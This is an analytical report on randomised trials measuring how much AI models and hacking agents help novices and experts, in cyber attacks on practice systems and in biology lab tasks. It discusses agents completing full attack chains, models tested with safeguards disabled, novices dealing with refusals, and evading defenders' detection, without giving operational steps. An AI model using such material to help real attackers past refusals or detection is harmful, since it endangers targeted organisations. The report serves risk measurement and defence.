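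On hard tasks, it is more plausible that AI widens the skill gap. When a model gets stuck, someone has to notice and know what else to try, as the developers did when they rescued their agent. However, the evidence is much weaker than for easy tasks, because no randomised trial has given experts hard challenges with and without AI. NeuroGrid's best human team solved challenges that agents could not, but this does not show that experts gain more from AI than novices do.

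The evidence on speed conflicts. In NeuroGrid, elite teams had the largest speed advantage, but novices sped up more than technical participants in RAND's trial and saved more time than experts in Meta's. The RAND and Meta trials deserve more weight because NeuroGrid compared different people using different amounts of computing. But the speed differences in those two trials were not statistically significant, so experts could still gain more speed when they can direct several agents at once.

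Skill at using AI may explain part of the disagreement, and researchers could test this at fairly low cost. They could measure hacking skill first, then randomly give half the novices and half the experts a short lesson in using the model before everyone attempts the same challenges with it. If the lesson closed most of the gap between novices and experts, it would mean that novices can quickly learn most of what gives experts their advantage with AI.

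## When an AI agent does the hacking

Hacking with an agent may take much less skill at using AI, because the agent writes most of its own instructions. The agent also runs the commands, which participants in Meta's and RAND's trials had to do themselves, so its user may have little to do beyond stating a goal.

### What the user still has to do

A chatbot user describes the problem, understands the answer, copies the suggested command, runs it, reads the output and decides what to tell the model next. One attack chain can take dozens of these cycles. An agent goes through the same cycle without the user, planning each step, running it and reading the result until it finds the flag or uses up its budget.

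No chatbot trial measured these steps separately. Records from the campus competition suggest that skill mattered most in describing the problem and correcting the model, and hardly at all in copying and running commands.

Users may not realise how much they contribute to the trouble they have with an AI assistant. After the contest, students blamed the assistant's flawed reasoning, invented facts and broken code for much of the time they had lost. Agents working on the same challenges did not have the same problems, so *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* suggests that many of the students did not understand what had gone wrong.

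Agents also did better in a 2025 student competition. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) compares autonomous agents, entries in which a person guided the model throughout, and hybrids of the two. The agents and hybrids completed more of the challenges that required repeated testing and tool use, where a chatbot user has the most copying and reporting to do. However, a team that can build an agent may also be better at hacking.

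### RAND's retest

After its human trial, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using two publicly available models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen and colleagues published the results on 25 June 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that almost no one using a chatbot had solved, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model fees.

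The researchers gave the agent straightforward prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. They also monitored it and helped it get past programs that had stopped responding.

Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use the progress another model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. They take this as a warning about real systems that their owners have only partly repaired after an attack. It also complicates the measurements, because a run that begins with another model's progress does not show what the second model could have done alone. Restoring the target before every run would solve this. The main result still holds, since some model had to make that progress.

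### Are these attacks now within novices' reach?

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that complex attacks are now accessible to anyone who can install Claude Code. They reason that if the prompts took no expertise to write, someone without expertise could have written them.

But the people who ran the agent were researchers who had already studied 157 participants' results on these challenges. They knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could probably tell a frozen program from a slow one. A novice might interrupt an agent that was doing well, or leave a stuck one running all night. Novices would also have to install the software and deal with any refusals from the agent. Sperisen and colleagues accept that installation may daunt some people, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help with it.

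A trial could separate the effect of the agent from that of its newer models by giving some novices the 2026 models as chatbots and others the same models as agents. The targets in the retest also had no defenders, so there was no penalty for an agent whose activity was easily detected.

Even so, there is a good case for RAND's claim, which does not require novices to do as well as the researchers did. If even one novice in five could now get an agent through the harder chains, that would be a very large change from 2025. Novices' habits may also suit agents better than chatbots. Many of the campus students pasted in a whole challenge with a short instruction, which is a poor way to use a chatbot but close to how people normally use an agent.

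Earlier cases suggested that a user could do very little and still succeed. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) describes how an Anthropic researcher named Lucas entered PicoCTF, a large contest for school and college students, and pasted the first challenge into Claude word for word. Once he had downloaded one extra tool, Claude solved the challenge at once, and it went on to reach the top 3 per cent. Lucas was not a novice, though, and a beginner might have got stuck at the download. Outside contests, Fadilpašić's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (2026) reports that a low-skilled attacker used agents to breach 14 companies.

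As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of novices using agents to hack. Such a trial could be small. If 2 per cent of novices could finish a hard chain without an agent and 50 per cent could finish with one, about 15 people in each arm would give a better than 80 per cent chance of a significant result. Recruiting might be harder, since people who have come to rely on agents may not volunteer for a trial that could put them in the arm without one.

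### One beginner and 29 contestants

The closest thing to such a trial had one participant. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a computer science student, who was also one of the paper's two authors, as she used an open-source hacking agent called CAI, mostly with Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7. She had never played a CTF, and her only security training was one university course. But she had about six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems, so RAND might have put her in its technical tier.

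The student first practised on challenges from another competition. She then attempted five from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge, and the researchers compared her results with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same ones.

| Challenge | Difficulty | Student with agent | Contestants who solved it | Contestants' average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | Beginner | Solved in 7 hours | 16 of 18 | 1.8 hours |
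| Cyber-Gateway | Easy | Solved in 1 hour | 7 of 7 | 0.8 hours |
| Nokia | Easy | Solved in 1 hour | 10 of 10 | 2.3 hours |
| KDF_Dream | Medium | Unsolved after 10 hours | 1 or 2 of 4 | 3.3 hours |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | Hard | Solved in 4 hours | 2 of 4 | 7.7 hours |

The count for KDF_Dream is uncertain because the paper gives an overall solve rate of 25 per cent but a breakdown by experience that adds up to two people out of four.

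Schachner and Wachter place the student within the range of intermediate competitors on several challenges. She reached that level by making more attempts, about two to nine times as many as the average contestant on each challenge, and spending less time on each one. Her slowest success was on the challenge meant for beginners. The agent could not use a debugging tool properly, so she had to do part of the work by hand, and someone without her technical background might have given up at that point.

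The 29 contestants are a weak comparison group. They volunteered through the competition's Discord server and reported their own times and results. As few as four answered questions about a given challenge, and people who had failed may have been less inclined to reply. About half said they used AI for individual tasks such as coding, and 10 per cent used autonomous agents, so the group does not represent people working without AI.

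A single subject can show that something is possible, in this case that a person with no hacking experience could solve a hard challenge with an agent from this period. Because the case was followed closely, it can also show where the help came from. The student said she had not known how or where to start, and that the agent gave her an overview of possible approaches and broke problems into small steps. This help resembles the onboarding uplift in RAND's trial. Afterwards she felt able to do beginner-level tasks on her own.

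Her case cannot show how much the agent helped, because nobody knows how she would have done without it. One person's result also cannot show what a typical novice would achieve, so Schachner and Wachter sensibly decline to run significance tests.

The researchers could have measured uplift in one person by taking ten similar challenges and choosing five at random for her to attempt with the agent, leaving the rest for her to attempt alone. If she had solved all five with the agent and none alone, the probability of that split by chance would be 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to choose five challenges from ten. That would be strong evidence that the agent helped her, although anything she learned from it could have carried over into the challenges she did alone. The result would not show whether the agent helps other novices.

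### When the tasks become too easy

Researchers call a test saturated when nearly every attempt succeeds. Sperisen and colleagues think CTFs may be approaching this point. Teams are also completing some contests more easily. According to ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026), 15 teams completed every challenge in Hack The Box's 2026 contest, up from three in 2025, even though the organisers had added challenges. Hack The Box says better preparation and reusable tools may explain part of the improvement.

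Some sets of challenges are still hard for agents. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code solved 19 of 30 web challenges covering 14 types of vulnerability. The researchers' own agents struggled with the same types of challenge. RAND's perfect score therefore does not extend to every set of challenges, and researchers running a trial could still find CTFs that are hard enough for agents, at least for the models that Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues tested.

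However, AI agents soon began to complete larger exercises. The AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an attacker must work through from end to end. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. CyberScoop reports that by May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten attempts, and had completed a second range that no model had solved before in three of ten.

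AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes one with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, two OpenAI models solved it in all 23 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

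Saturation has an odd effect on the comparison between novices and experts. Suppose an agent solves a challenge 95 per cent of the time whoever is using it, and that without it 5 per cent of novices and 70 per cent of experts succeed. Novices gain 90 points and experts gain 25, an interaction of 65 points in favour of novices. But the agent's success rate cancels out of the calculation:

interaction = (95 − 5) − (95 − 70) = 70 − 5 = 65

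The interaction equals the gap between experts and novices without AI. The trial would have found complete skill-levelling on that task, an important result for anyone worried about novices. It would not show whether experts use agents better than novices do, because the task gave them no chance to.

### Where skill could still matter

To find out what people contribute, a trial could add runs in which the agent works alone:

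human contribution = success of person with agent − success of agent alone

If the agent solved 60 per cent of the tasks alone, 55 per cent with novices and 80 per cent with experts, then novices would be lowering its success rate by 5 points and experts would be raising it by 20. A trial could show such differences only if the agent sometimes failed at the tasks and the user had some decisions to make.

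A CTF player is given a target known to have a weakness, while a real attacker has to find one and judge whether it is worth the effort. To test this skill, researchers could give participants a large network in which only a few machines are both vulnerable and valuable, limit the agent's budget, and score what each person obtains.

**Recovering from failure.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that agents lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors without human help, according to TechInformed. That finding is now partly out of date, since both Astra models in the Zero Energy runs built and repaired their own tools over many hours without help. Weaker models may still need help. RAND's agent needed it with hung processes, and the Austrian student's agent needed it with a debugger. Noticing that a program has hung takes little expertise, but finding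 another approach when the agent is stuck may take a lot.

**Checking results.** On a real network, an agent can report a weakness that doesn't exist, and its user has to decide whether to believe it without the flag that confirms a successful attack in a CTF. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested ten professionals and several agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall and found nine real vulnerabilities, but 18 per cent of its submissions were invalid. Agents in the study generally raised more false alarms than the professionals did. An expert might discard a false finding in minutes, whereas a novice might spend the rest of the session on it. Nobody has yet measured this difference, and the agents in that study worked without novices or experts directing them.

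**Avoiding detection.** An expert may know which actions are likely to alert a security team and restrict the agent accordingly, while a novice may not realize that detection is a concern. Most existing tests cannot measure this difference. In April 2026, AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond.

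### Trials with active defenders

Sperisen and colleagues propose that future tests include defenders who can detect and counter attacks. They add that AI may also be making defenders better, which a test of attack alone does not measure. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the Zero Energy results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

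Researchers have already run parts of such a trial. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), agents attacked and defended at the same time. The defending agents patched weaknesses in 54.3 per cent of cases, while the attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3 per cent. The defenders' lead disappeared once the researchers accounted for operational constraints on them. The two percentages also measure different tasks, so the gap between them does not reliably show which side was stronger.

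In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), 80 software and IT workers recruited online defended a simplified network against a live automated attacker. Each played 40 rounds, choosing one point in the network per round. The study shows that researchers can recruit defenders in useful numbers, but the task was closer to a board game than to running a security team. The researchers also did not randomly assign individuals to the two versions of the game. Neither study had human attackers, so neither could compare novices with experts.

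A trial with human defenders would be expensive. Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests with defenders are much more complex to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. If novices faced a stronger security team than experts did, a difference between defenders would look like a difference between attackers. This problem would largely disappear if every team faced attackers from all the arms without knowing which arm each attacker belonged to. An automated defence that disconnects an attacker after a fixed number of alerts would be cheaper and would treat everyone identically, but it could not investigate or adapt as people do.

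Such a trial would also need a new measure of success, because an attacker might reach the goal and be caught a minute later. Researchers could record how far each person got before the defenders noticed, and how long the defenders took to remove the attacker. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" detection. Novices with agents may only be able to outpace it. An agent that finishes in 40 minutes beats a team that takes an hour to respond, even if its user is clumsy. If the team responds in ten minutes, the attacker has to stay unnoticed, and experts may do much better. A trial could test this by randomly varying how quickly the defenders are allowed to act.

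## How cyber trials differ from biology trials

Biology is the other field in which researchers have run large uplift trials, because governments and AI developers fear that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. These trials differ from cyber trials in what researchers can safely ask people to do, how long the work takes, and whether experts get a model as well as novices. An AI agent can now carry out a practice cyberattack from start to finish, but in biology a person still has to do the laboratory work.

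### Novices in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report how Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, gave 153 novices up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. Nobody had more than two weeks' practice in the relevant techniques, though half had a background in a biological science. The researchers randomly gave 77 people AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Participants knew the goal of each task but got no instructions. The conditions were deliberately very challenging, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in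 molecular biology?*

Three of the tasks formed a core sequence. Four people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The researchers had planned for about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. Because so few people finished, the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to better detect small effects. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 25 out of 100 novices would complete a task without AI, about 36 would complete it with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 66. This estimate deserves less weight than a planned analysis, because the researchers decided to pool the tasks after seeing how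 few people had finished.

People with AI did get further. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the share of people who reached each step was higher with AI for 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Much of the benefit seems to have been help with getting started, like the onboarding uplift in RAND's cyber trial.

Hong and colleagues ran one test of whether the effect of AI access depended on earlier biology experience, and found no good evidence that it did (p = 0.27). They could run it only on the cell-growing task, because too few people completed the others. Every participant was a novice, so the test also can't show how AI access affects professionals.

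Some people took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. A reanalysis from November 2026 suggests that the models' advice was also to blame. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, went back to the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found that the advice was often wrong (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

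The reanalysis focused on a task in which participants chose pieces of DNA at a computer and then joined them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI arm as having requested the right pieces. Many of them had also requested wrong pieces, and their notebooks showed that they had used them. Only 29 people had made choices that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41 per cent of the 29 but only 21 per cent of the 56. The lower rate was why the manual work had looked like the main obstacle.

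The true success rate at the manual step may be lower than 41 per cent for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. The figures describe only people with AI, so they help explain why those people failed but do not change the estimate of uplift. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better than the 2025 models did, which suggests that the estimate will soon be out of date.

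A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, was much smaller. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, its users would still lead by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance. After a second attempt, four ChatGPT users and three internet-only users had finished, and laboratory tests confirmed the intended product for three and two of them respectively. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

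Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should describe in detail how people use AI instead of aiming for statistical significance. For example, while preparing their own study, they tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, and it kept telling volunteers to press red buttons that the equipment did not have. Such observations can show why AI helps or fails, but not which skill group gains more.

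### Written and computer-based tasks

AI made a much larger difference when novices answered biology questions at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight benchmarks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a joint study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to about 17 per cent with it. The researchers describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the odds of a correct answer, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high.

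AI did not help on one long virology task, where people without it scored 58 per cent and people with it scored 53. The researchers gave everyone the paper that explained the method, so AI users had no advantage in finding it. A mistake in the participants' instructions makes this result less reliable.

Four of the benchmarks also had scores from experts who worked without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. On a test of practical problems in virology, novices scored 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with it, while experts scored 22 per cent. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had up to an hour and a half.

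This comparison shows that novices with AI and plenty of time can outscore experts without AI, but not that novices gain more from AI than experts do. Novices gained about 23 points on the virology test, and experts would have gained more if they had scored above 45 per cent with AI.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a study of 50 biology experts, who had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students. A randomly chosen half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Participants wrote answers to questions about making a biological weapon, and specialists marked the answers out of ten.

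| Average gain with GPT-4, in marks out of ten | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Completeness | 0.41 | 0.82 |

In OpenAI's study, the experts gained more than the novices on both measures. In Meta's cyber study, novices completed more phases with AI and experts completed slightly fewer. But none of the gains in either study was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests, so the studies do not contradict each other.

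The students and experts also used different models. Experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while students had the standard version and spent time dealing with its refusals. By one count, about 10 per cent of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with 1 per cent of the experts'. Meta had given both its groups the same unmoderated model. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing its two groups, though its reason was that the students were more educated and experienced than it had intended.

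The marking may also have helped the experts. Anyone who missed an early step got no accuracy marks for more advanced ones, so extra detail from GPT-4 could earn more marks for people who had the basics right. On the other hand, about half the students used chatbots every day and very few of the experts did. The study therefore cannot show whether expertise itself made GPT-4 more useful.

### The two designs side by side

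| | Cyber trials | Biology trials |
|---|---|---|
| What participants do | Break into a practice computer | Harmless laboratory work or written answers |
| Time until they see whether a step worked | Usually seconds or minutes | Often days in a laboratory |
| Working time | One hour per condition in Meta's study, eight hours in RAND's | Hours for computer tasks, eight weeks in the largest laboratory trial |
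| Testing the same person with and without AI | Practical | Practical mainly for short questions |
| Manual skill | Typing | Essential in the laboratory |
| Role of experts | Sometimes have an AI arm | Usually a benchmark without AI |
| Public solutions | Full solutions to many practice machines | Published methods, and answers to some test questions |
| What an agent can do alone | A whole practice attack | Parts of the work done on a computer |

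### Doing the act or a harmless substitute

Participants in a cyber trial actually break into a computer, using the techniques of a real attack. This is harmless because the owner has given permission and the computer is isolated. Biology researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so they have to use substitute tasks and argue that success at these predicts success at the real thing.

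Biology trials also avoid teaching anyone a complete dangerous process. Hong and colleagues chose materials for each task that could not combine into anything hazardous, and OpenAI based each of its questions on a different biological agent. As a result, neither study tested a whole process. The novices in the laboratory trial received materials for a later task instead of using what they had made, so earlier mistakes could not spoil that task. They also did not have to buy supplies or equip a laboratory. RAND's attack chains tested more directly whether people could complete a series of connected steps, although the chains also left out much of a real attack.

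Safety also limits the number of participants in biology trials. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents, ran criminal background checks, and kept its study small because any participant might learn something dangerous. Teaching people to attack practice computers also carries some risk, but colleges and training companies routinely do it. Comparing how much novices and experts gain takes a large sample, which cyber researchers can recruit with fewer safety restrictions.

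### Fast and slow feedback

A mistyped command usually produces an error message at once, but a mistake with living cells may not show until the next day or later, when the person may no longer remember exactly what they did. A hacker can therefore try many of a chatbot's suggestions in one session, while a laboratory novice may have time to try only a few.

Suppose good advice raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 30 to 50 per cent. Someone with three attempts then has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, up from 66 per cent. With 20 attempts, the chance is over 99 per cent either way. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but in practice people learn from some failures and repeat others. Even so, accurate advice may affect completion more in a laboratory trial, where people can make only a few attempts. In a cyber trial, where they can make many, the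 same benefit may appear mainly as time saved.

Slow feedback could also change which skill group gains more. In the campus hacking competition, even skilled people usually ran a command and judged it by the result, which novices could also do. Hong and colleagues point out that biology novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. An expert who spots the error before an experiment may save several days, so the same model could help experts relatively more in biology than in hacking. OpenAI's results fit this idea but are not good evidence for it, because the experts had a different model and nobody carried out an experiment.

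### Long trials and repeated tests

Long trials lose participants, and the AI models available can change while they run. In the eight-week trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions to count as completing it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out before the trial ended, and participants could start using both, so the AI arm did not receive quite the same help throughout.

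The work is also expensive. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to an account by one of its authors published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. A team of four had worked on it for more than a year. The author considers the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. The author also notes that letting participants use an additional model costs little once they are in the laboratory, but a separate estimate for each model would require more participants.

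Testing the same people with and without AI would reduce the number of participants needed, but someone who has spent eight weeks learning laboratory work is no longer a novice. Short questions avoid much of this problem. Ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants switched between working with and without AI from one task to the next, and gave about 390 answers, based on the researchers' list of tasks. We can learn a lot about those ten people from their answers, but little about how much novices differ from each other. Another 47 people worked on longer tasks, typically one each, and each person worked either only with AI or only without it.

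Cyber challenges fall between these extremes. They involve several connected steps, but a person can attempt two in an afternoon, as Meta's volunteers did. People still learn from an hour of practice, but much less than from eight weeks in a laboratory.

### Manual skill

In the laboratory trial, participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations convey some laboratory skills better than text does. A chatbot can describe how to handle cells without contaminating them, but a beginner may need to watch someone do it.

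However, AI gave its clearest benefit in growing cells, which requires careful technique, and gave poor help with choosing pieces of DNA, which people do entirely at a computer, so the results do not divide simply between manual and mental work. Explaining why a biology novice failed requires considering both the person's manual skill and the model's advice. Hacking requires no comparable manual skill, so a participant's knowledge and judgement, the time limit and the model's mistakes can explain more of the outcome in a cyber trial.

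### Public solutions and refusals

Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two benchmarks posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early and asked people not to look at answers to the other. Cyber trials that use existing challenges have a similar problem.

The control group in a biology trial should be able to look up published laboratory methods, because real beginners could, and they would still have to make the methods work. OpenAI found that step-by-step methods were easier to find online than it had expected, which leaves AI less to add. A published solution to a hacking challenge is more like a leaked answer, because it may list every command needed for that machine. Copying it shows almost nothing about whether a person could attack another one.

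Biology trials also differ in how they handle refusals. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that AI companies add to block dangerous requests. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place. They found that few AI users had trouble with the safeguards, but this finding comes from participants' comments, so it may miss people who met refusals and did not mention them. It is therefore weak evidence on whether refusals hold back biology novices less than they hold back the novice hackers whom Aguirre and colleagues studied.

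### What agents can do in biology

Sperisen and colleagues' agent completed all of RAND's cyber challenges, but biology agents have so far done only some of the computer work. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as agents with specialised biological design software. Many of the agents scored close to 80 per cent when asked which program performed a given function. They did worse when the question described a realistic project, and most could not operate the software consistently. Models that run only on their developers' servers also often refused, or a filter blocked the request.

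The researchers wrote several versions of their instructions, with increasing biological detail, to imitate users who knew more. The extra detail improved performance on some tasks but not on others. An expert's knowledge may therefore help an agent less than expected, at least when the agent fails for reasons such as mishandling data. No experts or novices took part, so the experiment could not test other ways experts might help, such as noticing the agent's mistakes.

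A biology trial can measure what AI adds to a person's performance as long as a person has to do the laboratory work. This contribution is becoming harder to measure in hacking trials.

### Why experts are usually a benchmark in biology

A biology task that suits novices is often too easy for experts. Staff in Active Site's trial could already do the work that most participants failed at, so experts would probably have succeeded with or without AI. Testing experts would require harder problems, perhaps ones nobody has solved. METR's author warns that success is difficult to define for novel research and that potentially dangerous work needs closer oversight. OpenAI had experts work at a secure site, under supervision and without their phones, because some of them had a model that would answer dangerous questions.

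Experts' time is another obstacle. The 39 sessions take 156 hours. At an assumed fee of $100 an hour, 80 experts would cost about $1.25 million in fees, and few could leave their jobs for half of every working day over eight weeks. By comparison, Meta needed each of its experts for two and a half hours.

Biology experts specialise, so a researcher who has spent years on one virus may be unfamiliar with methods for another. Even a group of excellent virologists may not represent the threat that worries researchers most, such as the METR author's example of expert teams working on new weapon designs. Teams are also harder to recruit than individual novices. A penetration tester, by contrast, has skills much like those of a criminal hacker and can use them legally on a practice machine. Training sites already offer such machines at many levels of difficulty, and success is easy to check.

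An expert benchmark is cheaper to collect than results from experts with and without AI, and researchers can sometimes reuse it in several studies. They can use it to check whether AI has brought novices up to a recognisable standard, which is useful when the main concern is that more people could become dangerous. To learn whether AI also makes experts more capable, they need to test experts with and without it. Biology researchers can do this with written tasks, as OpenAI did, though the results would be easier to interpret if novices and experts used the same model. Cyber researchers can test experts on the attack itself, as Meta did.

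### Practices that cyber trials could adopt

**Pre-registration.** Hong and colleagues published their main outcome measure before participants started work, and finished their analysis plan and code before the analysts knew who had used AI. They later replaced the planned statistical test because so few people completed the core sequence. After the trial, they also lowered the pass mark for one task because the supplied materials had made the original mark unrealistic. Such changes could favour one arm, but readers can trust them more here because the people making them did not know which arm would benefit. Researchers running a cyber trial might face a similar decision if a practice network broke down halfway through a session.

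**Blinded scoring.** In the same trial, two coordinators collected samples under code names and shuffled the arms together before other staff measured them. Captured flags don't need blinded scoring, but partial credit for an attack often depends on how a reviewer interprets a log. Researchers could remove names, skill groups and AI access from the logs before anyone scores them. Otherwise, a reviewer might interpret an unclear log more generously if they know it came from a professional rather than a beginner.

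Blinding graders would not work perfectly, since they can sometimes recognise AI-assisted work. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were about 38 words longer and more often set out as step-by-step lists. OpenAI's graders did not know who had used GPT-4, but OpenAI accepts that participants who used it may have scored higher for completeness partly because they wrote more down. Cyber researchers could reduce this problem by scoring what happened on the target machine instead of how the commands looked.

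**Forecasts.** *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, collected predictions from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the laboratory results came out. According to Hong and colleagues, forecasters expected 27 per cent of people with AI to complete the core sequence and 12 per cent of those without AI. These recorded predictions made it clear that the result was a surprise. Cyber researchers could collect separate forecasts for novices and experts, which would show what informed people believed about the difference between the two groups before a small trial produced a noisy estimate of it.

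**Training everyone to use AI.** All participants in the laboratory trial had a four-hour lesson in using AI models before the researchers assigned them to an arm. In a cyber trial, such a lesson could make novices and experts more alike in their skill at using a chatbot, so any difference in uplift between them would more likely reflect hacking skill. The lesson would also make the results less representative of people who haven't had one.

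Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a task into parts that each person can attempt even after failing an earlier one. In a cyber trial, a participant who got stuck could continue on a fresh machine with the earlier phases already complete. The researchers also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. That advice is riskier because people with AI may fail such tasks too, as happened in Active Site's trial.

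The reanalysis of the DNA task was possible because researchers had saved the trial's notebooks and conversations. Cyber researchers could keep the same records and give participants' recorded questions to newer models. They could then check, at little expense, whether the advice had improved and whether novices' questions still got worse answers than experts' did. They would need a new trial to learn what people would do with the better advice.

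## What a gain in each group implies about real attackers

A trial measures how often volunteers break into practice computers. The harm hackers do also depends on how many there are, how often they attack, whom they target and what they do once inside. A gain in a trial is therefore only one part of an estimate of risk, and how much it matters depends partly on how closely the participants resemble real attackers.

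### How participants differ from attackers

Meta's volunteers were salaried employees attacking machines that the researchers had chosen. Criminals usually want money, so if one target is too difficult they can try another. Small gains therefore matter more than they appear to in a trial. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of breaking into any one company from 0.5 to 2 per cent. A trial of the usual size could not detect that 1.5-point gain. But if the novice tries 100 companies and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one break-in rises from 39 to 87 per cent.

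Other differences make trials overstate how much AI helps real attackers. Criminals can buy things that a trial's control group doesn't have. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe data theft by one to three people with about $10,000, who buy stolen login details instead of finding their own way in. AI helps someone who could have bought the logins less than a comparison with a control group using a search engine would suggest. Real attackers may also have teammates. The ransomware gangs in the same paper have about ten members, so someone who gets stuck can ask a colleague, whereas Meta's participants worked alone.

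A trial's time limit could bias the result either way. RAND gave people eight hours, but an attacker can spend weeks on a target. Some people in the control group would finish with more time, so a trial that counts them as failures overstates how much AI raises the completion rate. On a harder task that nobody finishes in eight hours, another week might be enough for the people with AI but not for the others, in which case the trial understates AI's effect.

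Participants in a trial don't risk prison, so they can run every command a model suggests, however conspicuous, while a criminal who did so might get caught. But fear of arrest also keeps people out of crime. A beginner who would never ask for help on a criminal forum might ask a chatbot, and a trial can't be used to count such people because everyone in it has already agreed to hack.

Certified penetration testers know many of the techniques that criminals use, but they are poorer stand-ins for state hackers, who may have tools that aren't for sale and may need to stay hidden in a network for months. Murray and colleagues say nobody can run a realistic uplift study of top state hackers attacking espionage targets.

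Trials seem more likely to overstate AI's value to organised gangs, which already have tools and colleagues, and to understate its value to a lone beginner who can try many targets.

### Whose gains matter more

The argument for worrying most about novices is that far more people lack hacking skill than have it, and that this shortage of skill limits how many attacks happen. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues study the risk from low-skilled, opportunistic attackers, which they call diffuse risk. They argue that these attackers have the most to gain from AI-written code.

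Many organisations may also have escaped attack because nobody competent was interested in them. A small firm with out-of-date software is hardly worth a professional's time, but it may suit a beginner with an AI agent. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if not already. New attackers may be harder to deter too, because nobody is watching a person who has never attacked anyone. A state agency, by contrast, has to consider how other governments will respond, and police may already be watching an established gang.

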